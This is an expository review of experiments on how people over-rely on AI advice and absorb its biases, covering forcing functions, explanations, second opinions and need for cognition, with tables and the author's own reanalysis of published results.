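People can pick up a bias from an algorithm and keep applying it when they no longer have the algorithm's help. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, demonstrated this with a fictitious disease. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample was positive. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the rest the rule was reversed. The AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled the ten that had 40 percent dark and 60 percent light cells.

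This is a systematic error about one kind of image, not an algorithmic bias between groups of people. It resembles such a bias because the mistakes are all in one category and go in the same direction.

In the first experiment, 85 psychology students who saw the AI's labels misclassified 2.2 of the ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for the 84 students who didn't see them. In the second, with 199 people recruited online, the AI's labels stopped after 60 samples. In the third, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

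| Group | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI in first part only | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, no AI | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI in first part only | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, AI in second part only | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. The last row also shows that successful practice on 40 samples did not protect people from those mistakes once the AI was introduced.

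Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the persistent errors. People may need time to return to careful inspection, or they may have learned a new rule for what counts as positive. The second seems more likely to me, because careless people should also have misclassified the mirror-image samples, with 60 percent dark cells, which the AI had always labelled correctly. In the second part of Experiment 2, people who had used the AI got only 2 percent of those wrong. Given five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, they classified an average of 2.9 in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not used it.

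After Experiment 2, 58 percent of the people who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, as did 81 percent of participants after Experiment 3. But the researchers asked only about errors, so they can't say how many people noticed that the AI always made them on the same kind of sample.

### How a small bias grows

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an algorithm and back to other people in experiments with 1,401 participants. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

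The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65 percent of new sets as "more sad". Programs can exaggerate a bias when their training data are inconsistent. If a program can't predict which sets people will call sad, but "sad" is slightly more common, it makes the fewest mistakes by classifying every set as "sad". A network that the researchers trained on random answers, 53 percent of them "sad", classified every set as "sad".

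In principle, the exaggeration makes the bias easier to find. By the statistical standard in the recruiting example, it would take about 2,000 answers to distinguish 53 percent from 50 percent and only about 80 to distinguish 65 percent from 50 percent. But this helps only someone who knows that half of the sets are really more happy, and participants had no way to check that.

Another 50 people judged 300 sets. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Once they began seeing them, they chose "more sad" in 56.3 percent of their initial answers on average, and in 61.4 percent by the final block. In further versions, the researchers changed the source of the answers or what they told people about the source.

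| Actual source | What people were told | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points |

Believing that an answer came from an AI roughly doubled or tripled the rate at which people switched. The gradual change in people's own judgement depended more on the answers themselves than on where people thought they came from, since the network's answers were more skewed than other people's. The small rise in the bottom row was not statistically significant.

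In a separate task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, but over 30 rounds their estimates still drifted up by about 2 points compared with when they worked alone. Another 50 people used only this algorithm, for longer, and their bias reached about 5 points.

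Participants believed that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two influences were equally strong and concluded that people underestimated the biased algorithm's effect. Comparing the influences requires putting an improvement in accuracy and an increase in bias on a common scale, so I would not rely much on their being exactly equal. Participants may also have thought about how much they meant to follow each algorithm and missed the slow drift in their own estimates.

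Glickman and Sharot also studied a social bias. They asked Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, for photographs of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated images and 38 percent of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

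If participants took the images as evidence about who does this job, they drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading sample. To notice that the sample was misleading, they would have needed to know something about real financial managers, only 44 percent of whom are men in the United States. The experiment did not test how long the effect lasts.

### When people do see bias

Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge reported in 2024 that people saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in those decisions themselves, even when the two were identical. They saw about as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, which suggests that people are lenient with themselves rather than especially suspicious of algorithms. Because the researchers asked participants to judge bias, the result does not show that they would have looked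 for it unprompted.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that when people assume algorithms are fair, they are less likely to recognise racial or gender disparities in automated decisions than in human ones, according to *Questioning Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2024).

Kim, Lee and Oh studied how people respond when they are told about a disparity rather than having to notice it themselves. They asked 604 people in the United States to think of a friend of another race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which an automated system treated the two of them differently, for example by charging one of them more for the same car insurance. For half of the participants, the friend was always worse off, and for the other half, the participant was always worse off. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

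| Participants | Who was worse off | Thought the outcome questionable | Trusted the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Friend | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| White | Participant | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| People of colour | Friend | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| People of colour | Participant | 5.4 | 2.5 |

Trust was low and suspicion high in every group. People of colour objected more when they were worse off themselves, but white participants objected more when their friend was worse off, which self-interest can't explain. Kim and colleagues think people were responding to what they know of discrimination in the real world, and white participants did rate the scenarios as more likely to happen when the friend was the victim.

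These participants knew how the system had treated someone from another group, which a single decision would not have shown them. The instructions had also ruled out most innocent explanations. The study therefore measures how people react to a disparity, not whether they would find one. It also had no comparison group in which the system treated both people equally, so some of the distrust may have been of automated decisions in general.

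The scenarios that aroused the most suspicion involved unequal insurance premiums, salaries and interest rates. One of the least suspicious was an automated job interview after which only one of two equally good candidates got an offer, although people thought this scenario the most likely to happen to them. They may have been less suspicious because an employer with one vacancy has to turn somebody down, which is an obvious innocent explanation for the rejection.

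### Where missing information is enough

The results on training data can be explained without anchoring or two-system thinking. Participants had no earlier number or answer to anchor on. Someone who does not know how a program learns from examples can study the photographs slowly and carefully and still see no reason to expect unequal treatment. But they can recognise unfairness without that knowledge when they see the program repeatedly misread Black faces.

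In the American hiring experiment, people who assumed that the program was neutral and had to choose between equally good candidates had a reason to follow it and almost no evidence against it. That is nearly enough to explain why they followed it. The default account, in which people accept an answer unless something seems wrong, also predicts this. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell participants that the program chose at random among the qualified candidates. People who trusted its judgement should then stop following it, while people who accepted its suggestions out of habit might continue.

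Anchoring is a more plausible explanation in the German experiment, where people started from a numerical score and, on average, corrected only part of a 10-point error. Insufficient adjustment from the score would produce that result, but so would two fifths of the participants removing the whole error and the rest removing none of it. If the people who removed it were the ones who had noticed the bias, participants who noticed it should have made larger corrections, but they did not. This favours anchoring only slightly, because the measure of correction was crude.

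People repeated an AI's errors after it was removed, and their first answers drifted before they saw the network's answers. Both effects look like learning, and anchoring on the output in front of them can't explain either. Glickman and Sharot accept that it can be rational to learn from an AI that seems better at the task, even when this means learning its bias.

Missing information is a poor explanation for the mistakes Vicente and Matute's participants made while they still had the AI. They knew the rule, the evidence was on the screen, and people without the AI made few mistakes. Many participants also knew that the AI made errors. Participants' own errors became more frequent as they went on, which suggests they were checking less and less. The default account explains this well. So does the resource-rational model, because checking took effort and mistakes had no real consequences.

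Vicente and Matute (2026) provide further evidence in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that information alone is not enough. In an experiment with 175 students, they told one group that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and another that it was right 80 percent of the time. The statements are equivalent, but the group that heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias. The wording probably affected how closely people checked, although some may have taken the mention of errors as a hint to look for them. In later experiments, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped, but people who received it still made more mistakes with the AI than others made without the AI.

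## Making people think before they accept an answer

If people accept an algorithm's wrong answers because they don't stop to think, making them stop and think should lead them to accept fewer. If the answer acts as an anchor, showing it later should also help. But neither change should help much if people have good reason to trust the source or don't know enough to spot the mistake. Experiments with these changes can therefore test why people accept wrong answers, as well as whether the changes work.

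A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to advice from AI.

### Three ways to slow people down

The team recruited 199 people online and showed them photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive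 person could see that one was missing.

In the simple designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and a short explanation. One version also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button if they wanted to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

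| Design | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Simple explanations | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think before they accepted its answer more than tripled the share of right choices and cut the share of people who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 64 to 48 percent. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The benefit was also small for the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. In these cases, people got both parts right 9 percent of the time with forcing and 3 percent without it.

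Across all meals, forcing brought no gain over simple explanations. It raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but the published averages suggest that it lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72 percent to about 67 percent. Because there were three times as many of those meals, the loss nearly cancels out the gain. These estimates are rough, since the averages are rounded and adjusted for differences between participants.

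The experiment can't show that thinking harder caused the improvement. The three forcing designs changed different things, and their results did not differ significantly. Someone who never clicked the button was working without an AI, and people without an AI did best on these meals. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing fewer wrong suggestions.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who trusted and liked the system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see a trade-off between designs that work and designs that people accept. But people may also have trusted the AI less because they noticed its mistakes.

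### Fewer accepted errors, no more correct answers

Any design that makes people warier can produce the same cancelling-out as in the meal experiment. Suppose an algorithm answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a person who rejects one of its answers gives the opposite one.

| Design | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
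| Makes people warier | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| Helps people spot errors | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |

These invented numbers show why a fall in over-reliance is not enough to call a design successful. The second and third designs both reduce it from 80 to 50 percent. But the warier people also reject six more right answers, which uses up the whole gain. In general:

*change in accuracy = (share of outputs wrong × fall in over-reliance) − (share right × rise in under-reliance)*

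If an algorithm is 80 percent accurate, over-reliance has to fall by four percentage points to offset each one-point rise in under-reliance, and by 19 points if the algorithm is 95 percent accurate. Wariness can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as when a doctor might miss a cancer.

### Judging faces before seeing the AI's answer

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested some of these delays separately. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The AI was right about 92.5 percent of the pairs. The researchers warned participants that it could be wrong but did not give them this figure.

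In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and could request it with a keypress for the other half. They requested it for only 27 percent of the pairs in that second half. Their overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When the answer was available only on request, they were slightly less accurate if the AI was right and slightly more accurate if it was wrong, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

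People were more likely to agree with the AI when they had asked for its answer than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked when they were unsure, which would explain why they then followed the advice. A request button therefore offers little protection when people most need it. In a second experiment, with 77 people, the AI's answer was always visible and participants could request a score for how similar the faces were, but this did not improve accuracy either.

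In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer in view. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The table shows the results as shares of all decisions.

| Result | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first, AI shown if it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right AI answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
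| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Answering first cut over-reliance by more than half by the usual count, which leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI on their own and so never saw its answer. With them included, wrong answers that matched the AI's rose from 2.1 to 2.8 percent of decisions.

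The result is hard to explain by anchoring. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake in 26 percent of their first, unaided answers. This rose to 38 percent after they saw the AI's answers, because some people gave up correct answers that the AI contradicted. When people saw the AI's wrong answer from the start, the figure was only 28 percent. So people made the AI's mistake more often when they answered before seeing it. This resembles the experiment by Fogliato and his colleagues, where people who answered first ended up closer to the algorithm.

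The comparison warrants caution because it rests on only about 260 decisions per design, and because when an answer appeared only after a disagreement, people may have taken its appearance as a warning that they were wrong. Kokje and colleagues point out that answering first looks better if the shared mistakes are left out, but leaving them out removes people's own errors from one group and not the other.

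The people who answered first were fairly good at choosing when to switch to the AI's answer. The published figures imply that they switched about 59 percent of the time when the AI was right and 16 percent when it was wrong. Their accuracy of 93.2 percent was still barely above the AI's.

Showing the AI's recommendation only when it differs from the person's own decision could work particularly badly against algorithmic bias. A recruiter who already favours the same group as the software would agree with most of its biased recommendations, so the design would rarely prompt them to reconsider.

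### Second opinions

Showing people a competing answer is another way to make them question an algorithm. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of each review. The researchers had collected these judgements beforehand and chosen people who agreed with the AI often, about half the time or seldom.

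Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in every group, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these changes would have lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points, according to the formula above. They would have improved accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about 66 percent of the time.

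A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than without them.

When the AI was wrong in the first experiment, people followed it less even if the second opinion repeated its mistake, so they were not simply choosing the majority answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that people used the overall level of disagreement to judge how good the AI was, then relied on it less in general. This would explain why they accepted fewer of its right answers as well as its wrong ones, and it would require little thought about any particular review.

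Participants probably didn't think much about the reviews. The reviews came to at least 5,600 words in total, yet half of the participants finished the first experiment in under three minutes, so that half can't have read most of the text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people combine two ready-made answers than about whether a second opinion makes them examine the first.

In a third experiment with 336 people, two of the three groups could request a second opinion. Only a little over a third of the people in those groups ever did, and they asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Results were more encouraging among 31 people who had requested opinions that usually agreed with the AI. Their over-reliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent among similar people who had no such option, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy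 was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers matched the two sets of people on age, education and other characteristics, but people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in ways that a questionnaire doesn't capture.

### An AI that argues the other side

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tried giving people reasons without an answer, whereas a second opinion gives only another answer. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered first and could revise after getting help from an AI.

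For one group, the AI recommended a category and highlighted the words that counted for and against it. For another, it highlighted evidence for and against every category but recommended none. For the third, it highlighted only evidence against the person's own choice and named an alternative. Half of the AIs were 90 percent accurate and half were 65 percent accurate, and participants knew how accurate theirs was. People working alone were right about 80 percent of the time.

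With the more accurate AI, the plain recommendation led to the most accurate final answers. With the less accurate AI, the evidence without a recommendation did best, though the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance on the less accurate AI but increased under-reliance. Each combination had only about 23 participants, so small differences could easily have gone undetected.

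The design of the devil's advocate may have limited its value. It objected to every answer, including those the AI would have given, so people couldn't tell from the mere presence of an objection whether they were wrong. They had to judge the objection from a few highlighted words. People in this group and the group without recommendations also never saw the AI's answer stated outright, which makes a wrong answer harder to follow. As in the meal experiment, this may partly explain why they over-relied on the AI less.

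The pattern fits the numbers in the table. Anything that makes the algorithm's answer harder to use is likely to reduce accuracy when the algorithm is better than the person, but can improve it when the algorithm is worse.

### Explanations and extra time

Explanations let people check an algorithm's reasoning without obstructing them, which seems a gentler way to make them think. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested explanations in personnel selection. Across five experiments, 1,403 students and human resources employees decided whether applicants met the criteria for a management job. Each person read 16 CVs, half of them from suitable candidates. For those who received advice, it was correct 75 percent of the time.

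Three of the experiments compared AI advice with and without an explanation. In two, the explanation coloured the words in the CV that had most influenced the AI's advice. In the third, bar charts showed how fully the applicant met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The middle columns combine people with and without explanations.

| Explanation tested | No advice | Advice right | Advice wrong | All advice, unexplained | All advice, explained |
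|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured words, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Coloured words, no time limit | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Bar charts | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 72.6 | 74.3 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 10 points in each experiment. Neither explanations nor removing the time limit significantly reduced the drop, although the experiment without a limit had only 143 participants. The time-limit result counts against the idea that people accept wrong answers because they are in a hurry. It counts less against the idea that they don't think enough, since people with unlimited time may not use it.

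People who received wrong advice were more confident when it came with a bar chart, even though the charts should have made some errors easy to spot. An error should have been clear, for example, if every bar showed that the applicant met the criterion but the AI still called the applicant unsuitable. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the advice acts as an anchor and directs attention to whatever fits it, which is close to Strack and Mussweiler's account of anchoring.

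Ordinary trust could also explain most of these results. The AI was right slightly more often than unaided participants, so following it when in doubt was sensible. In an earlier experiment of the series, people who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as people who followed right advice, which suggests they had not noticed anything wrong. The harm was also not specific to AI, since 162 human resources employees who received the same advice were about equally accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a new colleague.

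An explanation does not always make an answer easier to check. Coloured words show which parts of a CV the AI used, but a recruiter still has to read the CV to find out whether the candidate has the required experience. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The resource-rational model would predict this.

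### Questions about a language model's plan

Language models produce plans and whole documents, which take longer to check than a single recommendation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-generated work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted mistakes in three of the plans and carried them through to the drafts. One plan contained an unsuitable step, one left out a necessary step, and one added irrelevant steps.

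Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. One group then had to pick a step in the AI's plan and work out the assumptions behind it. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again.

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing the mental effort people reported. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. But people thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions of a design were a poor guide to its effect, as in the meal experiment.

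This is better evidence that forcing people to think helps than the experiments that delay or hide the output. Participants had already seen the plan and the draft and committed to a judgement, so the question can't have worked by hiding an anchor. But the amount of thinking doesn't seem to explain the effect, since two questions didn't work better than one. A question about assumptions directs people to what a plan takes for granted, which may help them find an unsuitable or missing step. There were only three mistakes, each in a different task, so Ghosh and colleagues could not tell which kinds of error the question helps with.

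Other recent results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people's decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. *Who Does What?* (2026) describes work in which people had to read, highlight or formulate something themselves, as intended protection against a language model's false statements, and cites it as a sign that forcing functions may even worsen automation bias. Forcing functions remain largely untested in conversations with chatbots. Shaw and Nave used payments and feedback to get people to reject more of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but these gave people a reason to think without forcing them to. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of forcing functions against manipulation in a longer conversation.

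### Withholding the answer when it is wrong

If a forcing function lowers accuracy whenever the algorithm is right, an obvious improvement is to use it only when the algorithm is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues had tried this by giving people more time when the AI's confidence was low. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) instead varied the kind of help people received (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*).

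Their participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person with particular goals, preferences and medical conditions. On each question, they got no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request both. The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help more or less at random. From the results, a program learned which kind had worked best in each of 64 situations, which differed in what the question was about, how much the person knew, their need for cognition and whether the AI was right.

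The program worked out what was "best" from a score for each question:

*score = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help*

Setting λ (lambda) to 0 made the program optimize only for a correct answer to the current question, while setting it to 1 made it optimize only for the person learning enough to answer a similar question alone.

The researchers tested the resulting policies on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people with the accuracy policy made more correct choices than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, they also did better than people who always saw an explanation alone or who got random kinds of help. Some groups outperformed the AI. Half of the participants in the first experiment were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the AI, and half of those in the second were right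 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the AI.

The policy achieved this largely by withholding the AI's wrong answers. It usually showed people a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it mostly offered no help, or a button for requesting help that many people ignored. The policy could do this because the researchers had used the answer key to supply it with information about when the AI was wrong.

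A real system would have no answer key. If it did, it could recommend the other set of exercises whenever its first choice was wrong, and be right every time. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic. A practical version would have to rely on the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty, and it would help only to the extent that the AI had low confidence when it was wrong. An AI that is confidently wrong about one group of people would keep showing its recommendations for that group.

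Accuracy rose because people saw fewer wrong answers, and nothing suggests that they examined the ones they did see more carefully. The experiments therefore show that selective help can work, but they do not support the theory that inspired forcing functions.

### Learning more and over-relying more

A result from the same experiments is direct evidence against shallow thinking being the only cause of over-reliance. Buçinca and her co-authors argued in 2021 that people follow wrong suggestions because they rarely think about each one. If so, people who engage more with what an AI tells them should learn more and follow fewer of its mistakes.

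Learning is a reasonable, if indirect, measure of engagement. In the larger experiment, participants answered nine questions without help before working with the AI and nine more afterwards. Among people who scored lower on need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who saw recommendations and explanations. The explanation-only group also chose the wrong exercises more often when the AI was wrong. In the smaller experiment, how much people learned was almost uncorrelated with how much they over-relied on the AI (0.008, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.12).

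The AI's explanations show how this could happen. Suppose someone wants to become more flexible and the choice is between yoga and pilates on one side and running and rope skipping on the other. When the AI was wrong, its explanation might be that running maximises the intensity the person can manage. A participant who took this in would have learned something true about exercise, but it has nothing to do with flexibility. A participant who had to work out an answer from this fact could think quite hard about it and still choose running.

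Both differences only just reached statistical significance, and they appeared in only one half of the participants. When the researchers compared all six policies at once, they found no significant differences in learning. Buçinca and colleagues also point out that an explanation praising one of the exercises may have come across as a recommendation. If so, the people who saw only explanations may simply have followed what they took to be advice.

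Even so, the result helps explain several failures of forcing and explanation. A person can accept a wrong answer because they ignored the reason for it, or because they read the reason and found it convincing. A 30-second wait may help someone who ignored the reason, but someone who found it convincing has already thought about it and needs to notice that it is irrelevant. Asking what the AI has assumed, as Ghosh and colleagues did, is more likely to help them notice this than asking them to take longer.

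## How need for cognition changes these effects

Forcing functions make people stop and think, but people with a high need for cognition do so unprompted because they enjoy it. If people accept an algorithm's errors because they think too little, those who score high on this trait should accept fewer. Some experiments support this, finding that high scorers do better when an AI is wrong, but in others they consult it more, follow more of its mistakes or behave like everyone else.

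### Measuring the trait

The need for cognition scale measures how much people like thinking, not how good they are at it. Cacioppo and Petty's 1982 version had 34 statements, and in 1984 they and Chuan Feng Kao published a version with 18. People rate how well each statement describes them. Agreeing with "I would prefer complex to simple problems" raises their score. Jones and colleagues used three statements that lower the score when people agree with them, including "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much."

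Experiments with AI usually use very short versions. Jones and colleagues used three statements, Buçinca's teams four, and Shaw and Nave five. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, used six. Their version had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.8. Alpha measures how consistently people answer statements that are supposed to measure the same thing, and its usual maximum is 1. A standard formula estimates how reliability changes with length:

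*new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

where *r* is the old reliability and *k* is the new length divided by the old. If all the statements are equally good, a reliability of 0.8 with six statements implies about 0.92 with 18, 0.73 with four and 0.67 with three.

Both of Buçinca's teams also split people into high and low groups at the median need-for-cognition score. With a reliability of 0.73 and normally distributed scores, about one person in six would end up in the wrong group, which makes any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

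Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggests that need for cognition is distinct from both intelligence and a general suspicion of machines. The correlations among the experiment's trait measures, which included trust in AI and a two-minute intelligence test, all lay between −0.19 and 0.18. At that strength, one trait accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in another, although such short tests make correlations look weaker than they are. Küper and colleagues found no relationship between need for cognition and trust in an AI, but they cite work by Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy that linked the trait strongly to trust in algorithms.

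### Anchoring without an algorithm

Theories of anchoring make different predictions about whether people who enjoy thinking are less affected by anchors. If anchoring occurs because people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, those who enjoy thinking should adjust further from it. If it occurs because the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, more thinking could produce more of those facts. If people treat the anchor as a hint, the effect of thinking should depend on whether the hint is useful.

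Epley and Gilovich reported in 2006 that people high in need for cognition adjusted further from anchors they had generated themselves. This fits their theory of adjustment, which they did not extend to anchors people are given, such as an algorithm's output.

In 2008, Kevin Blankenship, Duane Wegener and colleagues gave people anchors and distracted some of them to limit how much they could think. The anchors influenced both groups, but the estimates of people who weren't distracted lasted longer and better resisted later attempts to change them. A person who considers an algorithm's output carefully might likewise end up more attached to it. But distraction is temporary, so the study is only indirect evidence about need for cognition, which is a lasting trait.

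Studies of who is most susceptible to anchoring have given inconsistent results, as Predrag Teovanović noted in 2019. One likely reason is that individual susceptibility is hard to measure. Röseler and other researchers concluded in separate work that the usual measures are unreliable, which weakens any correlation with a trait:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)*

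If the true correlation between need for cognition and resistance to anchoring is 0.3, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the anchoring measure only 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.15. Researchers would need roughly 350 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, instead of about 85 with perfect measures. A null result from a smaller study is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

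### Consulting, accepting and correcting

A person who gives an algorithm's wrong answer has usually consulted the output and then accepted it. Someone who rejects the output still has to find the right answer. Need for cognition could affect any of these three steps, and a count of errors alone doesn't show which.

Suppose two people working alone would each get half of 100 puzzles right, and a chatbot gives the wrong answer to all of them. Both people follow 80 percent of the chatbot answers they see and correct the rest. The one who consults the chatbot on 60 puzzles gets 32 right, and the one who consults it on 40 gets 38 right. The second person does better because they consult the chatbot less, though both are equally critical of what it says.

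Something like this may have happened in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which people could consult ChatGPT on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with a higher need for cognition were less likely to consult it, with an odds ratio of 0.65 for each standard deviation on the scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). If people with a given score had a 50 percent chance of consulting the chatbot, those who scored one standard deviation higher would have about a 39 percent chance. They also did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong (odds ratio 1.86).

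Once they had consulted the chatbot, however, people higher in need for cognition were not reliably less likely to follow it (odds ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51, p = 0.41). If a typical person follows 80 percent of the answers they look up, that interval corresponds to between 59 and 86 percent for people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition. The result is therefore compatible with a large protective effect at this second step, or a modest harmful one.

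The second experiment's results were no clearer. Need for cognition did not significantly predict whether people followed the chatbot (p = 0.16). People who used the chatbot at least twice averaged 3.36 on the need for cognition scale, compared with 3.57 for those who used it less, and Shaw and Nave report a very small p-value for this difference. But their test has more than 2,400 degrees of freedom, although only 485 people took part, so it seems to count each person several times. Their other analysis of who used the chatbot found only a trend (p = 0.10).

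When Shaw and Nave pooled their data, need for cognition did predict whether people followed or corrected the wrong answers they had looked up. The table converts the published odds ratios into approximate odds, starting from the average across all the experiments. The middle column shows how much higher the odds of a correct answer were when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The last column shows how many wrong answers people followed for each one they replaced with the correct answer.

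| Person | Effect of the chatbot being right | Wrong answers followed per correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 times | 3.7 |
| Higher need for cognition | 13 times | 1.7 |
| Higher fluid intelligence | 11 times | 1.4 |
| Higher trust in AI | 45 times | 16 |

("Higher" means one standard deviation above average.)

The middle column combines all three steps, because people who never open the chatbot are unaffected by whether it is right. The last column combines only the second and third. It excludes people who rejected a wrong answer and then gave another wrong one, so it partly measures who can solve the puzzles. Someone who enjoys puzzles has probably had more practice at them. To show that need for cognition makes people more critical of an AI, researchers would have to compare people who differ in need for cognition but solve the same number of puzzles without an AI.

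The pooled result is consistent with the first experiment, whose wide interval includes an effect of this size. Still, trust in AI mattered much more than need for cognition. A different trait, need for cognitive closure, also predicted following the chatbot in the first experiment. People who score high on it want a definite answer and dislike ambiguity, which a chatbot's answer removes.

### When people who like thinking ask for more help

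Buçinca and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in the first stage of their research on choosing exercises for fictional people. On some questions, participants could click to see an AI's recommendation and explanation. Those high in need for cognition clicked 52 percent of the time, and those low in it 21 percent.

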